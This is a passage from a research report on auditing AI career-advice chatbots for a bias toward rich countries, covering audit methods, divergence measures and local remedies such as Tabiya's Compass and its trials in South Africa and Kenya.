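A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so one answer per country isn't enough. If a model mentions LinkedIn in half of its answers, 20 runs would estimate that share to within about 22 percentage points. Fifty runs, the number used in both studies of the laid-off friend, would narrow the margin to about 14 points.

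Repeating prompts more times can't make up for having too few prompts or models. To account for this, Wang and Suresh recalculated their results 5,000 times, each time with a new random selection of their models and prompts. Among the American models with no added instructions, American rules were 28 percentage points more common in answers to English prompts than in answers to Chinese ones. The 95% interval was wide, from 17 to 40 points, even though the whole study had 2,520 answers.

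The audit should also use the languages users write in. According to *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a model's error rate on facts about a country changes with the language of the question. Translations should not add clues about the country. Mor-Lan and colleagues, for example, told their translators to use the general Hebrew word for a parliament rather than "Knesset", which would have pointed to Israel.

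If a model asks where the user wants to work, the auditor should answer. The reply could be scripted so that it is the same every time, such as "I live in Lusaka and want to stay here". Raters could then judge the advice that follows, and they should record separately whether the model asked. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave no answer to 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt included no context. The study counts these as errors, but a model giving career advice may be right not to guess the country at first.

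Asking for advice in two ways would also help. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental-health recommendations from 41 models, combined open questions with ratings of fixed lists of options, and its method is intended for others to adapt. A career audit could ask which jobs the bookkeeper should consider, then have the model rate 30 jobs that exist in Lusaka. If a model rates "accounts clerk at a farmers' cooperative" highly but never suggests it, the model can recognise a good local option when it is listed but doesn't generate it unprompted.

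Such an audit would be manageable. With eight countries, each user profile needs 33 prompts: one that names no country, eight that name a country of work, eight that name a nationality, and 16 that name both (eight nationalities in each of two countries of work). Five profiles and 20 runs would produce 3,300 answers per model in each language. Raters could judge a random quarter of them.

### Who should judge the answers

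People who have recently hired staff, advised job seekers or looked for work in a country are the best judges of whether career advice would work there. They could check whether the suggested jobs exist, whether the user could get one, and whether people get hired by applying in the suggested way. They should also check a sample of wage claims against a labour survey and a sample of licence claims with the licensing body, since even local experts may be out of date.

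Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Wang and Suresh hid the models' names and showed the answers in random order. One person labelled which country each answer assumed, and a second independently labelled 150 of the answers. They agreed on 83% of those 150 (kappa 0.78). Judging whether a job is realistic is harder than identifying the assumed country, so each answer would need at least two local raters.

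Some panels may also be stricter than others. If Zambian raters give their country's advice an average of 3 out of 5 and Canadian raters give theirs 4, the Canadian advice may be better or the Canadian raters may be more lenient. Yes/no questions such as "Does this employer exist?" reduce this problem. Both panels could also rate the same few answers about general skills to show how far their standards differ.

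Using another AI model as the judge is cheap and fast, and it can work for simple labels. Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of their AI judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92%. But a judge with the same American assumptions as the model being tested might miss the bias, which is why Wang and Suresh used people.

The choice of AI judge can also change the result. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), Henseke, Davies and colleagues had nine models rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The models ranked them in fairly similar orders, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. An AI judge might therefore show which of two chatbots gives advice that fits Zambia better, but a claim such as "62% of the advice fits" would need local people to confirm it.

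Raters also need to allow for advice that is right in both places. Mor-Lan and colleagues did this for facts with a subtraction:

Excess = share of answers with the American fact − share expected because that fact is also true locally

Suppose 60% of answers for Zambian users recommend a LinkedIn profile, and local raters think it would help 40% of those users. Only the excess of 20 percentage points should count as a sign of bias in the audit.

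### Measuring the distance between two sets of jobs

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two distributions are, such as the jobs in a country and the jobs a model suggests. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. *The Resume Paradox* (2023), which used it to compare the language of men's and women's résumés, gives the standard formula:

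JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

P and Q are the two distributions, and M is their average. D(P‖M) is the sum, over all job groups, of p × log₂(p ÷ m), where p and m are the group's shares in P and M.

Here is an invented example with three job groups:

| | Professional | Sales and service | Farm and elementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's jobs (P) | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| The model's suggestions (Q) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
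| Average (M) | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |

"Elementary" jobs are those that need little training, such as cleaning and casual labour. For the country's jobs, the calculation is:

D(P‖M) = 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.375) + 0.25 × log₂(1) + 0.70 × log₂(0.70 ÷ 0.375) = −0.145 + 0 + 0.630 = 0.485

D(Q‖M) is also 0.485, because the model's shares are the country's shares in reverse. The divergence is therefore 0.485 bits, a large difference.

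Suppose the researchers instead compare suggestions with an even spread, one-third in each group, as Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues did across countries and genders. The model above scores 0.137. A model whose suggestions match the country's jobs exactly also scores 0.137, because 5/25/70 is as uneven as 70/25/5. Comparison with an even spread therefore can't distinguish a model that fits the local labour market from one that defaults to a rich country's. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that a society may not need equal numbers of every occupation, and that the right mix may differ between countries.

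Divergence can also reveal two of the failures without outside data. If the divergence between a model's suggestions for work in Zambia and in Canada is near 0, the model is probably insensitive to country. But the divergence should be near 0 if the suggestions are for Zambians and Canadians who all want to work in Toronto.

How near 0 an unbiased model scores depends on the number of suggestions, because small samples differ by chance. In the example, a model that drew its suggestions at random from exactly the right distribution would still score about 0.04 on average with ten suggestions, and less than 0.01 with 50. Researchers can estimate this noise by comparing two batches of answers to the same prompt.

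A single number, such as the Geographic Representation Score that Shailya and colleagues used for universities, leaves out a lot of detail, so readers also need the underlying shares and job titles.

### What to compare the suggestions with

The 0.485 figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it uses the wrong comparison for many users. If most people in a country farm, a model whose advice matched the country's current mix of jobs would recommend farming to most accounting graduates. Comparing the advice with online vacancies creates the opposite problem, because they leave out most informal work.

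US data would be an even worse benchmark. *Unboxing Occupational Bias* (2024) measured bias as distance from US labour statistics, and found that adding 32 examples from those statistics to the prompt reduced it by 65% on average. That measure may be reasonable for American users, but a model advising Kenyans would score well by describing the American labour market.

The source of the statistics doesn't always matter much. *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (2020) compared American and national statistics as benchmarks for measuring gender bias in several languages, including Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese. The two kinds of statistics were strongly correlated, and the national ones were only slightly better at detecting bias. But these statistics measured the share of women in each occupation, which probably varies less between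 countries than the share of people who farm.

Three other references are more suitable for career advice.

| Reference | Data source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs attainable for someone with the user's profile | Labour force surveys, filtered by education, age and region; studies that follow graduates | Repeats past discrimination |
| Openings over time | Repeated labour force surveys that ask when people started their jobs | Surveys may be old or infrequent |
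| Expert judgement | Local advisers, employers and recent jobseekers | Slow, and experts can share the same blind spots |

The choice of comparison group can reverse which model appears more biased. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of recent graduates in the example country have professional jobs, 45% work in sales and service, and 10% do farm or elementary work. Measured against this distribution, the model that suggested 70/25/5 scores only 0.047. A model that matched the distribution of jobs in the whole country would score 0.336, because it would suggest farm work to far too many graduates.

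The best starting point for measuring the bias is the jobs people can attain, but the richest data come from developed economies. *CAREER*, a model that predicts a worker's next job, was trained on the résumés of 24 million people, according to *LABOR-LLM* (2024), and it sorts their locations by US state. In *KARRIEREWEGE*, Senger, Campbell and colleagues provide more than 500,000 career paths linked to ESCO, the European job list, and note that such public data are scarce. For poorer countries, a study that follows graduates into work, like the one Jones and Santos ran in Mozambique, would be more useful than either. But its results shouldn't limit which jobs a model can suggest. A model that suggests becoming an electrician to a woman hasn't made a mistake just because few women in her country have done so.

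Openings matter because a common job may have few vacancies and a rare one may be growing fast. Measuring them by counting everyone who started a job in the past year would include informal work. Researchers shouldn't ask an LLM to predict openings, since its forecast could contain the bias they want to measure. A simpler method may do as well. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) found that a moving average of past figures was highly competitive with LLMs for short-term forecasts.

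A panel of experts can judge things that no survey covers, such as whether a small accounting firm in Lusaka would hire a bookkeeper without a degree. But careers advisers can also be biased toward rich countries, so the panel should include employers and people who recently found work.

Researchers could also ask human advisers the same questions as the chatbots. A British project, described in the Nuffield Foundation's *Trialling an evaluation framework for LLM-powered careers advice*, will compare AI tools, human advisers and combinations of the two in a pilot with 120 students aged 16 to 19. A similar comparison in Zambia would show whether a chatbot's advice fits the local labour market any worse than the advice people can already get.

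### What would count for and against bias

Before collecting any answers, researchers should decide which results would change their minds. The table gives a possible standard for each failure, using Zambia and Canada.

| Failure | Evidence of bias | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Rich-country default | With no country given, answers use rich-country facts more often than overlap explains | The model asks for the country or says which one it has assumed |
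| Insensitivity to country | Advice for Zambia and Canada differs no more than repeated answers for Zambia do, in places where local raters say it should | Jobs, pay and ways of applying change as local raters expect |
| Nationality stereotyping | In Canada, Zambians get lower-paid suggestions than Canadians with the same record | Only advice on permits and recognition of degrees changes |
| Local factual error | A larger share of checked claims is wrong for Zambia than for Canada | Error rates are similar, and so is the number of specific claims |

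The number of claims matters in the last row because a model can avoid errors by being vague. If it makes ten specific claims about Canada and gets one wrong, but makes only two about Zambia and gets both right, the Zambian user has still received less help.

Poor advice alone doesn't show a bias toward rich countries. If Canadians and Zambians both get a generic list of skills that local raters find equally unhelpful, the model is giving poor advice to both. The general preference for AI careers that Trabelsi and colleagues found wouldn't show the bias either, unless it is more pronounced in advice for Zambia. Stronger evidence would be advice for Zambia that Canadian raters consider sound for Canada but Zambian raters consider unworkable at home.

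The pattern should also hold for most models, user profiles and wordings. If it appears only for accountants, or disappears when the prompt says "job" instead of "career", it may be real but is too narrow to support a claim about poorer countries in general. The size of the gap also matters, because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a sample of thousands of answers. Local raters could set a minimum gap before the audit starts, such as one extra unworkable suggestion in every ten.

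## Can prompts, local data or purpose-built tools correct it?

Prompts, local data and purpose-built tools can each probably correct part of the bias, but no known trial shows that adapting AI advice to a local labour market gets people better work. Two randomised trials in South Africa and Kenya, each with about 4,000 people, are testing Compass, a chatbot that the non-profit Tabiya built for jobseekers in poorer countries. No results appear to be published yet, and neither trial compares local advice with generic advice.

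The table lists the remedies from the smallest change to the largest.

| Remedy | What it could correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The user states their place and constraints | Rich-country default | Local facts that the model lacks |
| The model asks for them | Rich-country default, including for users who wouldn't think to mention where they live | Local facts that the model lacks |
| The model looks up local vacancies and wages | Insensitivity to country, local factual error | Work that nobody advertises |
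| Developers train the model further on local material | Insensitivity to country, misread local terms | Facts that change after training |
| A purpose-built tool, with or without a counsellor | All three of these failures, if its data are good | High upkeep, and a risk of narrowing people's choices |

None of these is aimed at nationality stereotyping. A user can make it less likely by saying where they want to work and leaving out where they come from.

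### Telling the model, or having it ask

The easiest remedy is a more detailed prompt. A young woman in Kisumu, Kenya, might write: "I live in Kisumu and want to work here. I finished secondary school and helped in my aunt's shop for two years. I have a phone but no laptop, and I can spend 2,000 shillings on training." These details make it clear that American licences, most coding courses and the AWS exam are unsuitable.

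The African and university audits used much less detailed prompts, so naming a country or asking for somewhere nearby may have reduced bias less than a full description would have. Concrete details reduced bias in Adamczyk and colleagues' test of school counselling.

A prompt can't supply facts that the model never learned. The user also has to know what to mention, and people who have never had career guidance are the least likely to know.

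Developers can take over that work by having the chatbot ask questions, as Wang and Suresh recommend. Three questions would cover most of what the woman in Kisumu wrote: where she wants to work, what she has done so far, and what she can afford. A longer interview could bring out more but would cost more for people who pay for mobile data. In the South African trial of Compass, participants get 40 rand for a single online task to offset their internet costs, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record plans for their experiments.

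### Looking up local vacancies and wages

A chatbot can also consult a database before it answers, a technique called retrieval. Nguyen, Vo-Thanh and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Agent for Real-Time Analysis of the Vietnamese IT Job Market*, built such a system in four steps:

1. A program collected 3,745 job advertisements from Vietnamese recruitment sites between 1 July and 8 August 2025.
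2. An LLM sorted the text of each advertisement into fields, such as job description and requirements.
3. Software compared the requirements with a library of 299 computing skills and attached the ten closest skills to each job.
4. When a user asks a question, the chatbot writes a database query, reads the result and bases its answer on it.

The researchers asked their system and an ordinary chatbot, which they don't name, for the three skills most in demand in Vietnamese computing jobs. Their system listed requirements analysis (1,583 mentions), business analysis (1,571) and English (1,538). The chatbot listed back-end development, front-end development and cloud computing, including AWS, and warned that its figures were estimates because it had no access to live vacancies.

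English is the kind of local detail that generic advice can miss. The other two skills are less convincing because the software attaches ten skills to every job, however poor the match. The 1,583 "mentions" are therefore probably labels the software assigned, not requests from employers. "Requirements analysis" may even have come first because the software was comparing it with text about requirements. The user can trace the number to a database, as Nguyen and colleagues stress, but the number may still be wrong.

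They compared the two systems on this one question and didn't test whether the advice helped anyone. The database held only computing jobs, which also limited what the chatbot could suggest. When a user said they enjoyed creative work and design, the chatbot recommended designing apps or digital products, and gave the number of vacancies and typical pay. These may be good suggestions, but the database had no vacancies for tailors, sign painters or wedding photographers.

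Retrieval makes advice local only if the data it draws on are local. *Career Compass*, an American chatbot unrelated to Tabiya's Compass, retrieves from O*NET and US labour statistics. A user in Hanoi would get American facts, which would seem more authoritative because they came from an official source.

### Training on local material

Further training can teach a model what local terms mean. Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Job Matching* (2025), using Ethiopian vacancies advertised on websites, on notice boards and in government gazettes. Some were photographs of printed notices. Trained staff gave each advertisement the code of its closest match in ESCO, the European classification of occupations.

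The researchers started with a small ready-made language model that compares texts by meaning. Given only the job title, it picked the right ESCO occupation for 38% of 542 test vacancies. Training it on 210,175 pairs of matched Ethiopian and ESCO job titles raised accuracy to 54%. With the full text of the advertisement, accuracy rose from 33% to 50%. The training pairs left out the titles used in the test, so the gains didn't come simply from memorised answers.

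A career tool built on the best version would still start from the wrong occupation for 46 of every 100 vacancies. ESCO has 3,007 occupations, so some of the wrong choices are probably close to the right one, but others are far off. A version of the system that first extracted the job title from the text classified an advertisement for a "Subject Specialist" to teach in a secondary school as a securities analyst post.

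Saroglou and colleagues also considered having GPT-4 and Gemini assign the codes directly, but found that these models often invented codes. Newer models may do better. All of the vacancies were in English, so the results don't show how well the method works in Amharic.

Training works well for information that changes slowly, such as job titles, the names of qualifications and the words people use for their work. It works badly for wages and vacancies, because a model trained in January has no data on a factory that closes in March. Training on local speech is also different from training on the local labour market, and Afolabi and colleagues' test of Nigerian facts suggests that even excellent dialect data might not help with jobs. TechCabal's *Kenyan AI startup bets on local dialects as proof gap remains* describes a company that relies on its own collection of Kenyan language data, called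 Swaweb. The company hasn't said how large the collection is, how well it covers different regions or how often it is updated.

### How Compass draws out skills

Compass combines several of these remedies. It asks questions, uses local vacancies and relies on a list of skills that Tabiya has adapted for poorer countries. Tabiya grew out of research at the University of Oxford and gives away its software for governments and charities to adapt.

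The list starts from ESCO, which covers few of the ways people get by without a formal job. *Mapping the Unseen Economy* (Meyer, Khan and Ouahioune, 2024) explains how Tabiya extended it. Tabiya used surveys, interviews and existing research to find out how people spend their time, including on childcare, cooking and managing a household budget. It matched these activities to skills that employers already value and placed them within the ESCO structure. A woman who has never had a paid job can then have her skills described in the same terms as those of an applicant who has.

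Keeping ESCO as the base lets job sites and public employment services add the new entries to systems they already use. But the structure remains European, and someone still has to notice and add any occupation that exists only in Mombasa or Durban.

Meyer and colleagues also recognise a risk in translating housework into employers' language. Running a household budget is real experience, but if a profile presents it as equal to a bookkeeping qualification, employers may dismiss the whole exercise.

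The conversation itself had four stages when Tabiya released Compass in 2024, according to Benisis and Preta (2024), in *Exploring Compass*:

1. Compass introduces itself and answers questions about the process.
2. It asks for basic facts about each work experience, and prompts for unpaid, informal and voluntary work.
3. It asks open questions about what the person did in each role.
4. It turns the answers into a list of skills.

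Compass uses a separate AI agent for each part of the process, and each agent passes its results to the next. The prompt about unpaid work matters because many people wouldn't count that work as experience. Someone who types "I have no experience" into an ordinary chatbot may get advice for a school leaver, even if she has sold food outside a bus station for five years. Compass is designed to draw out her experience of buying, pricing and customer service.

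This approach should also make the model less likely to rely on stereotypes, because its suggestions start from what a person has done. Some risk remains, since the model still infers skills from the person's description. For example, it might infer "management" for a man who ran a family stall but "customer care" for a woman who did the same. An audit could test for this by changing only the name in the description.

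### How Compass matches people to jobs

Many job sites match keywords, so an applicant who wrote "design graphics" would miss a vacancy that asked for "creative suite software". Baier and Meyer, in *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Guidance, and Personalized Matching*, a set of slides from September 2025, describe a method that gives credit for related skills:

1. The skills list becomes a network in which each skill is a point and lines join related skills.
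2. A program takes many random walks along the lines. Skills that keep turning up near each other get similar sets of numbers.
3. The similarity of two skills is the cosine of the angle between their sets of numbers, which is 1 for identical skills.
4. A fit score, U, combines the jobseeker's coverage of the essential skills, the optional skills and the broader skill groups that the job requires.
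5. The program multiplies fit by p, an estimate of the chance of success.

Rank score = U × p

The slides show how a jobseeker with experience in photography and broadcasting compares with a vacancy for a communications and marketing intern. The scores appear to follow the order of the rows:

| Jobseeker's skill | Skill in the vacancy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Photography | Photography | 1.00 |
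| Collaborate in developing marketing strategies | The same | 1.00 |
| Meet deadlines | Plan schedule | 0.82 |
| Set up broadcast equipment | Create campaign schedule | 0.71 |
| Design graphics | Use creative suite software | 0.77 |
| Work closely with news teams | Work in a marketing team | 0.77 |
| Adapt to changing situations | The same | 1.00 |

An exact keyword match would give the jobseeker credit for three of the seven skills, or 43%. The average similarity is 6.07 ÷ 7, or 0.87. This average shows how much related skills can add, but it isn't the fit score, which treats essential skills, optional skills and skill groups separately.

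Some of these links are more believable than others. People who meet deadlines have usually learned to plan a schedule, and anyone who designs graphics on a computer has probably used similar software. Setting up broadcast equipment is weak preparation for scheduling a marketing campaign. The slides connect the two by reasoning that someone who sets up equipment on time can manage time, which scheduling requires. The same reasoning would apply to any job that requires punctuality, such as driving a bus.

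The method's workings are visible, though, so a counsellor could see the 0.71 and ignore that row. It is harder to discount advice from a chatbot that gives only a conclusion, such as "You'd be great at marketing".

The chance of success, p, is also a rough estimate. On the slides, it includes the supply of opportunities at a location and the age of the vacancy, which are useful details that generic advice leaves out. But these factors don't show how many other people have applied or whether the manager has already promised the job to a relative. The young people and mentors consulted in Kenya raised this problem themselves, telling the team that employers there prefer personal introductions to platforms.

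The matches draw on different data in the two countries. In South Africa, Baier and Meyer used about 4,000 entry-level jobs from SAYouth, the national youth employment platform. Soft skills made up only about 8% of the key skills in these advertisements, which weakens the case for the standard tip to improve your communication skills. In Mombasa, the team has been collecting data on training places and career paths as well as jobs, some of them only partly formal. This should give a better picture of the city's labour market than formal vacancies alone.

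### What the South African trial compares

Jasmin Baier, Christian Meyer and Aarya Shinde are running the South African trial with Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, the organisation behind SAYouth. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Personalized Information, and Youth Unemployment in South Africa* (2025), the trial covers about 4,000 unemployed people aged 18 to 35. A randomly chosen half can use Compass to describe their experience and produce a CV. Most of the others complete an unrelated online task and use SAYouth as usual, while about 200 pick their skills from a fixed form.

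The trial has a 2×2 design because it also tests how to deliver bad news. A random half of participants get a message naming one of their skills that employers want. The other half get the same message plus a line about their skills that are in less demand. Both versions recommend the same next step, so any difference in job search between the groups should come from the bad news.

That comparison could help show whether telling jobseekers about low demand for a skill discourages them, which the Ugandan experiment described earlier left open. Jobseekers in that experiment became discouraged and searched less after hearing nothing from employers, but a line about low demand for one skill is less personal than silence and comes with an alternative. If it still discourages people, developers will have to be careful about how chatbots present accurate local odds.

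The main outcomes include interviews, job offers, and employment and earnings after about three months. The trial can reliably detect effects as small as 0.089 standard deviations. If 30% of the comparison group had found work, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 34%. This is good sensitivity for a trial of this kind, but White's review put the average effect of career guidance on employment at 0.04 standard deviations, less than half as large. If Compass does no better than average, the trial will probably miss its effect, so finding no effect wouldn't prove that there was none.

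Baier and Meyer had expected first results in January 2026, but the trial was still running then. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the team extended the intervention from December 2025 to June 2026, and in July it moved the end of the trial to 30 November 2026, which has only just passed.

### What the Kenyan trial compares

The Kenyan trial asks whether an AI adviser can replace a human one, or works better alongside one. Baier (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, describes six groups:

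| Group | People | Compass's recommendations | Human mentor | AI session on taking action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,000 | No | No | No |
| Human only | 1,000 | No | Yes | No |
| AI only | 500 | Yes | No | No |
| AI only, with action session | 500 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI and human | 500 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI and human, with action session | 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mentors are slightly more experienced young people from the same coastal communities as the jobseekers. They come from Swahilipot Hub, a youth organisation in Mombasa, and the National Council of Churches of Kenya. Each jobseeker can have up to six sessions of about half an hour, according to *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026). In the combined groups, the mentor sees the jobseeker's skills, preferences and ranked recommendations, but not the conversation with Compass.

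This division of labour makes sense because Compass can compare a person with hundreds of openings, while a mentor may know which hotel manager hires by word of mouth. In the Kenyan consultations, some people found AI models "not Kenyan" because the models couldn't refer to local figures such as the chief, who represents the government in a community. Mentors doubted that AI could replace them because they thought shared experience made young people listen.

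Jobseekers may accept a recommendation but not act on it, so in the action session the AI helps them plan when and how to act. Comparing groups with and without this session shows whether guidance works by informing people or by prompting them to act. The job-search plan that raised employment in the earlier South African workshop suggests that prompting action may matter a great deal.

Baier will measure employment and earnings after six to nine months, and how well each person's job matches the preferences they gave at the start. Measuring the match is important because a tool that pushed everyone into the easiest available work could raise employment while leaving people in jobs that don't fit their preferences. The trial runs until July 2027.

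Baier's study has about 1,000 people in each of its four main categories, enough to detect an effect of guidance as small as about 0.1 standard deviations. To detect whether AI and mentors strengthen each other, that effect would have to be at least about 0.17 standard deviations, so Baier treats the question as exploratory.

Neither trial can show how much localisation helps. Compass users get a long conversation, a local skills list, local opportunities and a CV, while the comparison group gets none of these. If Compass users find more work, the reason could be the Kenyan data, the CV or the hour spent thinking about their experience. An ordinary chatbot might have achieved the same result. To isolate the effect of the local data, the researchers would need another group that used Compass without it.

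### Other tools built for local jobseekers

South African universities are working on their own tools. Nosipho Mavuso, an IT lecturer at Walter Sisulu University, surveyed 180 of its IT students for a doctorate at Nelson Mandela University. Generic online career tools had failed these students by ignoring costs, regional inequality and poor internet access, according to Nelson Mandela University's *Change the world* (2026). The students said that tools designed in the US or Europe recommended careers that didn't exist in their provinces or that required resources they lacked, iAfrica reports.

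The students' complaints match the pattern in the audits, though the sample covers only one department at one university. Some had chosen IT only because no other course would take them, and knew little about what the work involved. Mavuso proposes a framework for designing career guidance around students' backgrounds and the university's teaching capacity, curriculum and AI policies. It has no working prototype yet, so nobody can say whether its advice would be better.

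Tim Köhler, an economist at the University of Cape Town, is studying whether a career guidance tool can help unemployed young people who lack information about the labour market, and the university plans a randomised trial. The Schmidt Sciences foundation is funding the study, according to UCT News' *UCT researcher wins global grant to study AI and youth unemployment*, and UCT (2026) reports on an April workshop on how AI could support young jobseekers. The tool is meant to run on slow connections and to cover training and informal self-employment as well as jobs, according to AcademicJobs' *Groundbreaking UCT AI Youth Employment Study*. If it does, it will cover some of the work that vacancy data leave out.

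Rafiki AI, a career advisor that already has users, was launched on WhatsApp in April 2025 by the Kayode Alabi Leadership and Career Initiative, which began counselling young people in poor Nigerian communities in 2017. It builds on a counselling method that looks at a person's interests, strengths, limitations and purpose, according to BusinessDay's *Initiative secures ₦75m cloud credits for Africa's first generative AI career advisor*. Asking users about their limitations is a simple way to bring up money, distance and family duties, which they might not mention to an ordinary chatbot.

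BusinessDay reports that nine months after its launch, Rafiki had 9,339 users in 60 countries, 90% of them in Nigeria. They had exchanged about 82,500 messages with it, or roughly nine each. The organisation values this guidance at over $466,000, which is what 9,339 counselling sessions would cost at $50 each. That figure is only right if a few WhatsApp messages are worth as much as a session with a counsellor. These numbers don't show whether the advice was right for Nigeria or helped anyone find work.

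Such evidence is typical of the field, including in rich countries. FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence*, a British article on AI in career guidance, notes that very little research goes beyond whether a tool is workable and whether people accept it. Researchers in Rwanda are comparing AI-powered skills reports with standard digital ones, and IPA's *Can Digital Skills Reporting Improve Youth Employment and Entrepreneurship in Rwanda?* expects results in 2027. That trial should show more clearly than the Compass trials what AI adds to a skills report, but like them, it won't compare local with generic advice.

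### Identical CVs, and the cost of keeping data current

A tool that works in a trial may work less well once everyone has it. People in Kenya told Baier and Meyer they feared that AI would make all CVs look the same, and that employers would then stop trusting CVs and rely even more on referrals. That would hurt the people these tools are meant to help, who have the fewest contacts. Compass also writes CVs, so it could add to the problem.

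The South African trial is too small to show whether Compass would still give jobseekers an advantage if many of them used it. SAYouth connects more than 4.3 million young people to opportunities, according to CSAE's *Skills-based hiring in South Africa*, and the trial offers Compass to about 2,000 of them, or one in every 2,150. An employer is therefore unlikely to receive two Compass CVs for the same job. If half the applicants had one, the advantage might disappear. Some people who found work through Compass may also have taken jobs that other SAYouth users would have got.

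For informal experience to count, employers would also have to change how they hire. Otherwise, a jobseeker with a perfect record of her unpaid work could still lose out to someone with a certificate. CSAE, an Oxford research centre, is working with Tabiya and Harambee on a separate evaluation of job advertisements that describe skills instead of credentials.

Local data also cost money to maintain. In Ethiopia, people had to collect printed notices and learn three occupational classifications before they could label the vacancies. This work has to continue because employers advertise new jobs every month. If a typical vacancy in a city closes after four weeks, a database updated every eight weeks would consist almost entirely of closed vacancies just before each update. The chatbot would still present them fluently, and might be more convincing than a generic one because it named real firms.

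Tabiya notes that commercial labour-market systems are designed for rich countries and cost far more than organisations in poorer countries can afford. Free software removes only part of that cost. Apollo, a project manager at the charity DataKind who helped build a job-matching algorithm for Mombasa, says a local staff member is essential for building trust and hearing about problems. Grants often pay to build such tools, but a tool that launches well but has no budget for its third year may eventually give worse advice than a general chatbot with web search.

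Someone who wants to sell food for a living needs advice on prices, suppliers, permits and credit, so even an up-to-date vacancy database will be of little use to them. Educate!'s *Scaling Business Coaching and Support to Young People Across Rural Kenya* describes an AI coach meant to give this kind of advice to young people in areas where many never finish secondary school.

### When local advice aims too low

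Correcting the bias could also go too far, because a tool that uses data on which jobs are common nearby may stop mentioning the others. Mavuso's students had good reason to complain about careers that didn't exist in their provinces, but a student in the rural Eastern Cape might want to move to Johannesburg. A tool that hid every job outside her province would deny her the information she needs to decide.

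Ranking options by fit multiplied by chance of success can have the same effect. Suppose the jobseeker with photography experience has three options, and her phone shows the top two. The numbers are invented, except for the internship's fit, which is the average worked out above.

| Vacancy | Fit | Chance of success | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant | 0.55 | 20% | 0.110 |
| Call-centre agent | 0.65 | 15% | 0.098 |
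| Marketing intern | 0.87 | 5% | 0.044 |

The internship suits her best, but she never sees it. She can apply for all three jobs, and multiplying the two numbers would make sense only if she could apply for one, because the score would then be the average fit she can expect. If the outcomes are independent, the two jobs on her screen give her a 32% chance of at least one offer. Adding the internship raises this to 35% and gives her a chance at the job she would most like.

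The estimates of success may also reproduce past discrimination. If few women in Mombasa have become electricians, the trade could rank lower on every woman's list, which would still look neutral and local.

Baier has taken some precautions in the Kenyan trial, where the agent that runs the action session has instructions to be honest about trade-offs, to speak of odds instead of guarantees, and not to press people towards jobs that are easy to get. But the session works from a fixed ranking that already favours jobs with a high chance of success. The fit score in Kenya does reflect what people say they want, which should help those with clear ambitions more than those who have learned not to expect much.

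Local tools can also widen people's choices. Baier and Meyer observe that young people in Kenya often see only a few narrow career paths, and the photography example shows how a skills network can lead to a job the person might not have considered. Compass could protect that benefit by reserving one place on every list for the best-fitting job, whatever the odds of getting it, and stating those odds: "About one in twenty people with your experience gets a post like this. It takes an evening to apply."
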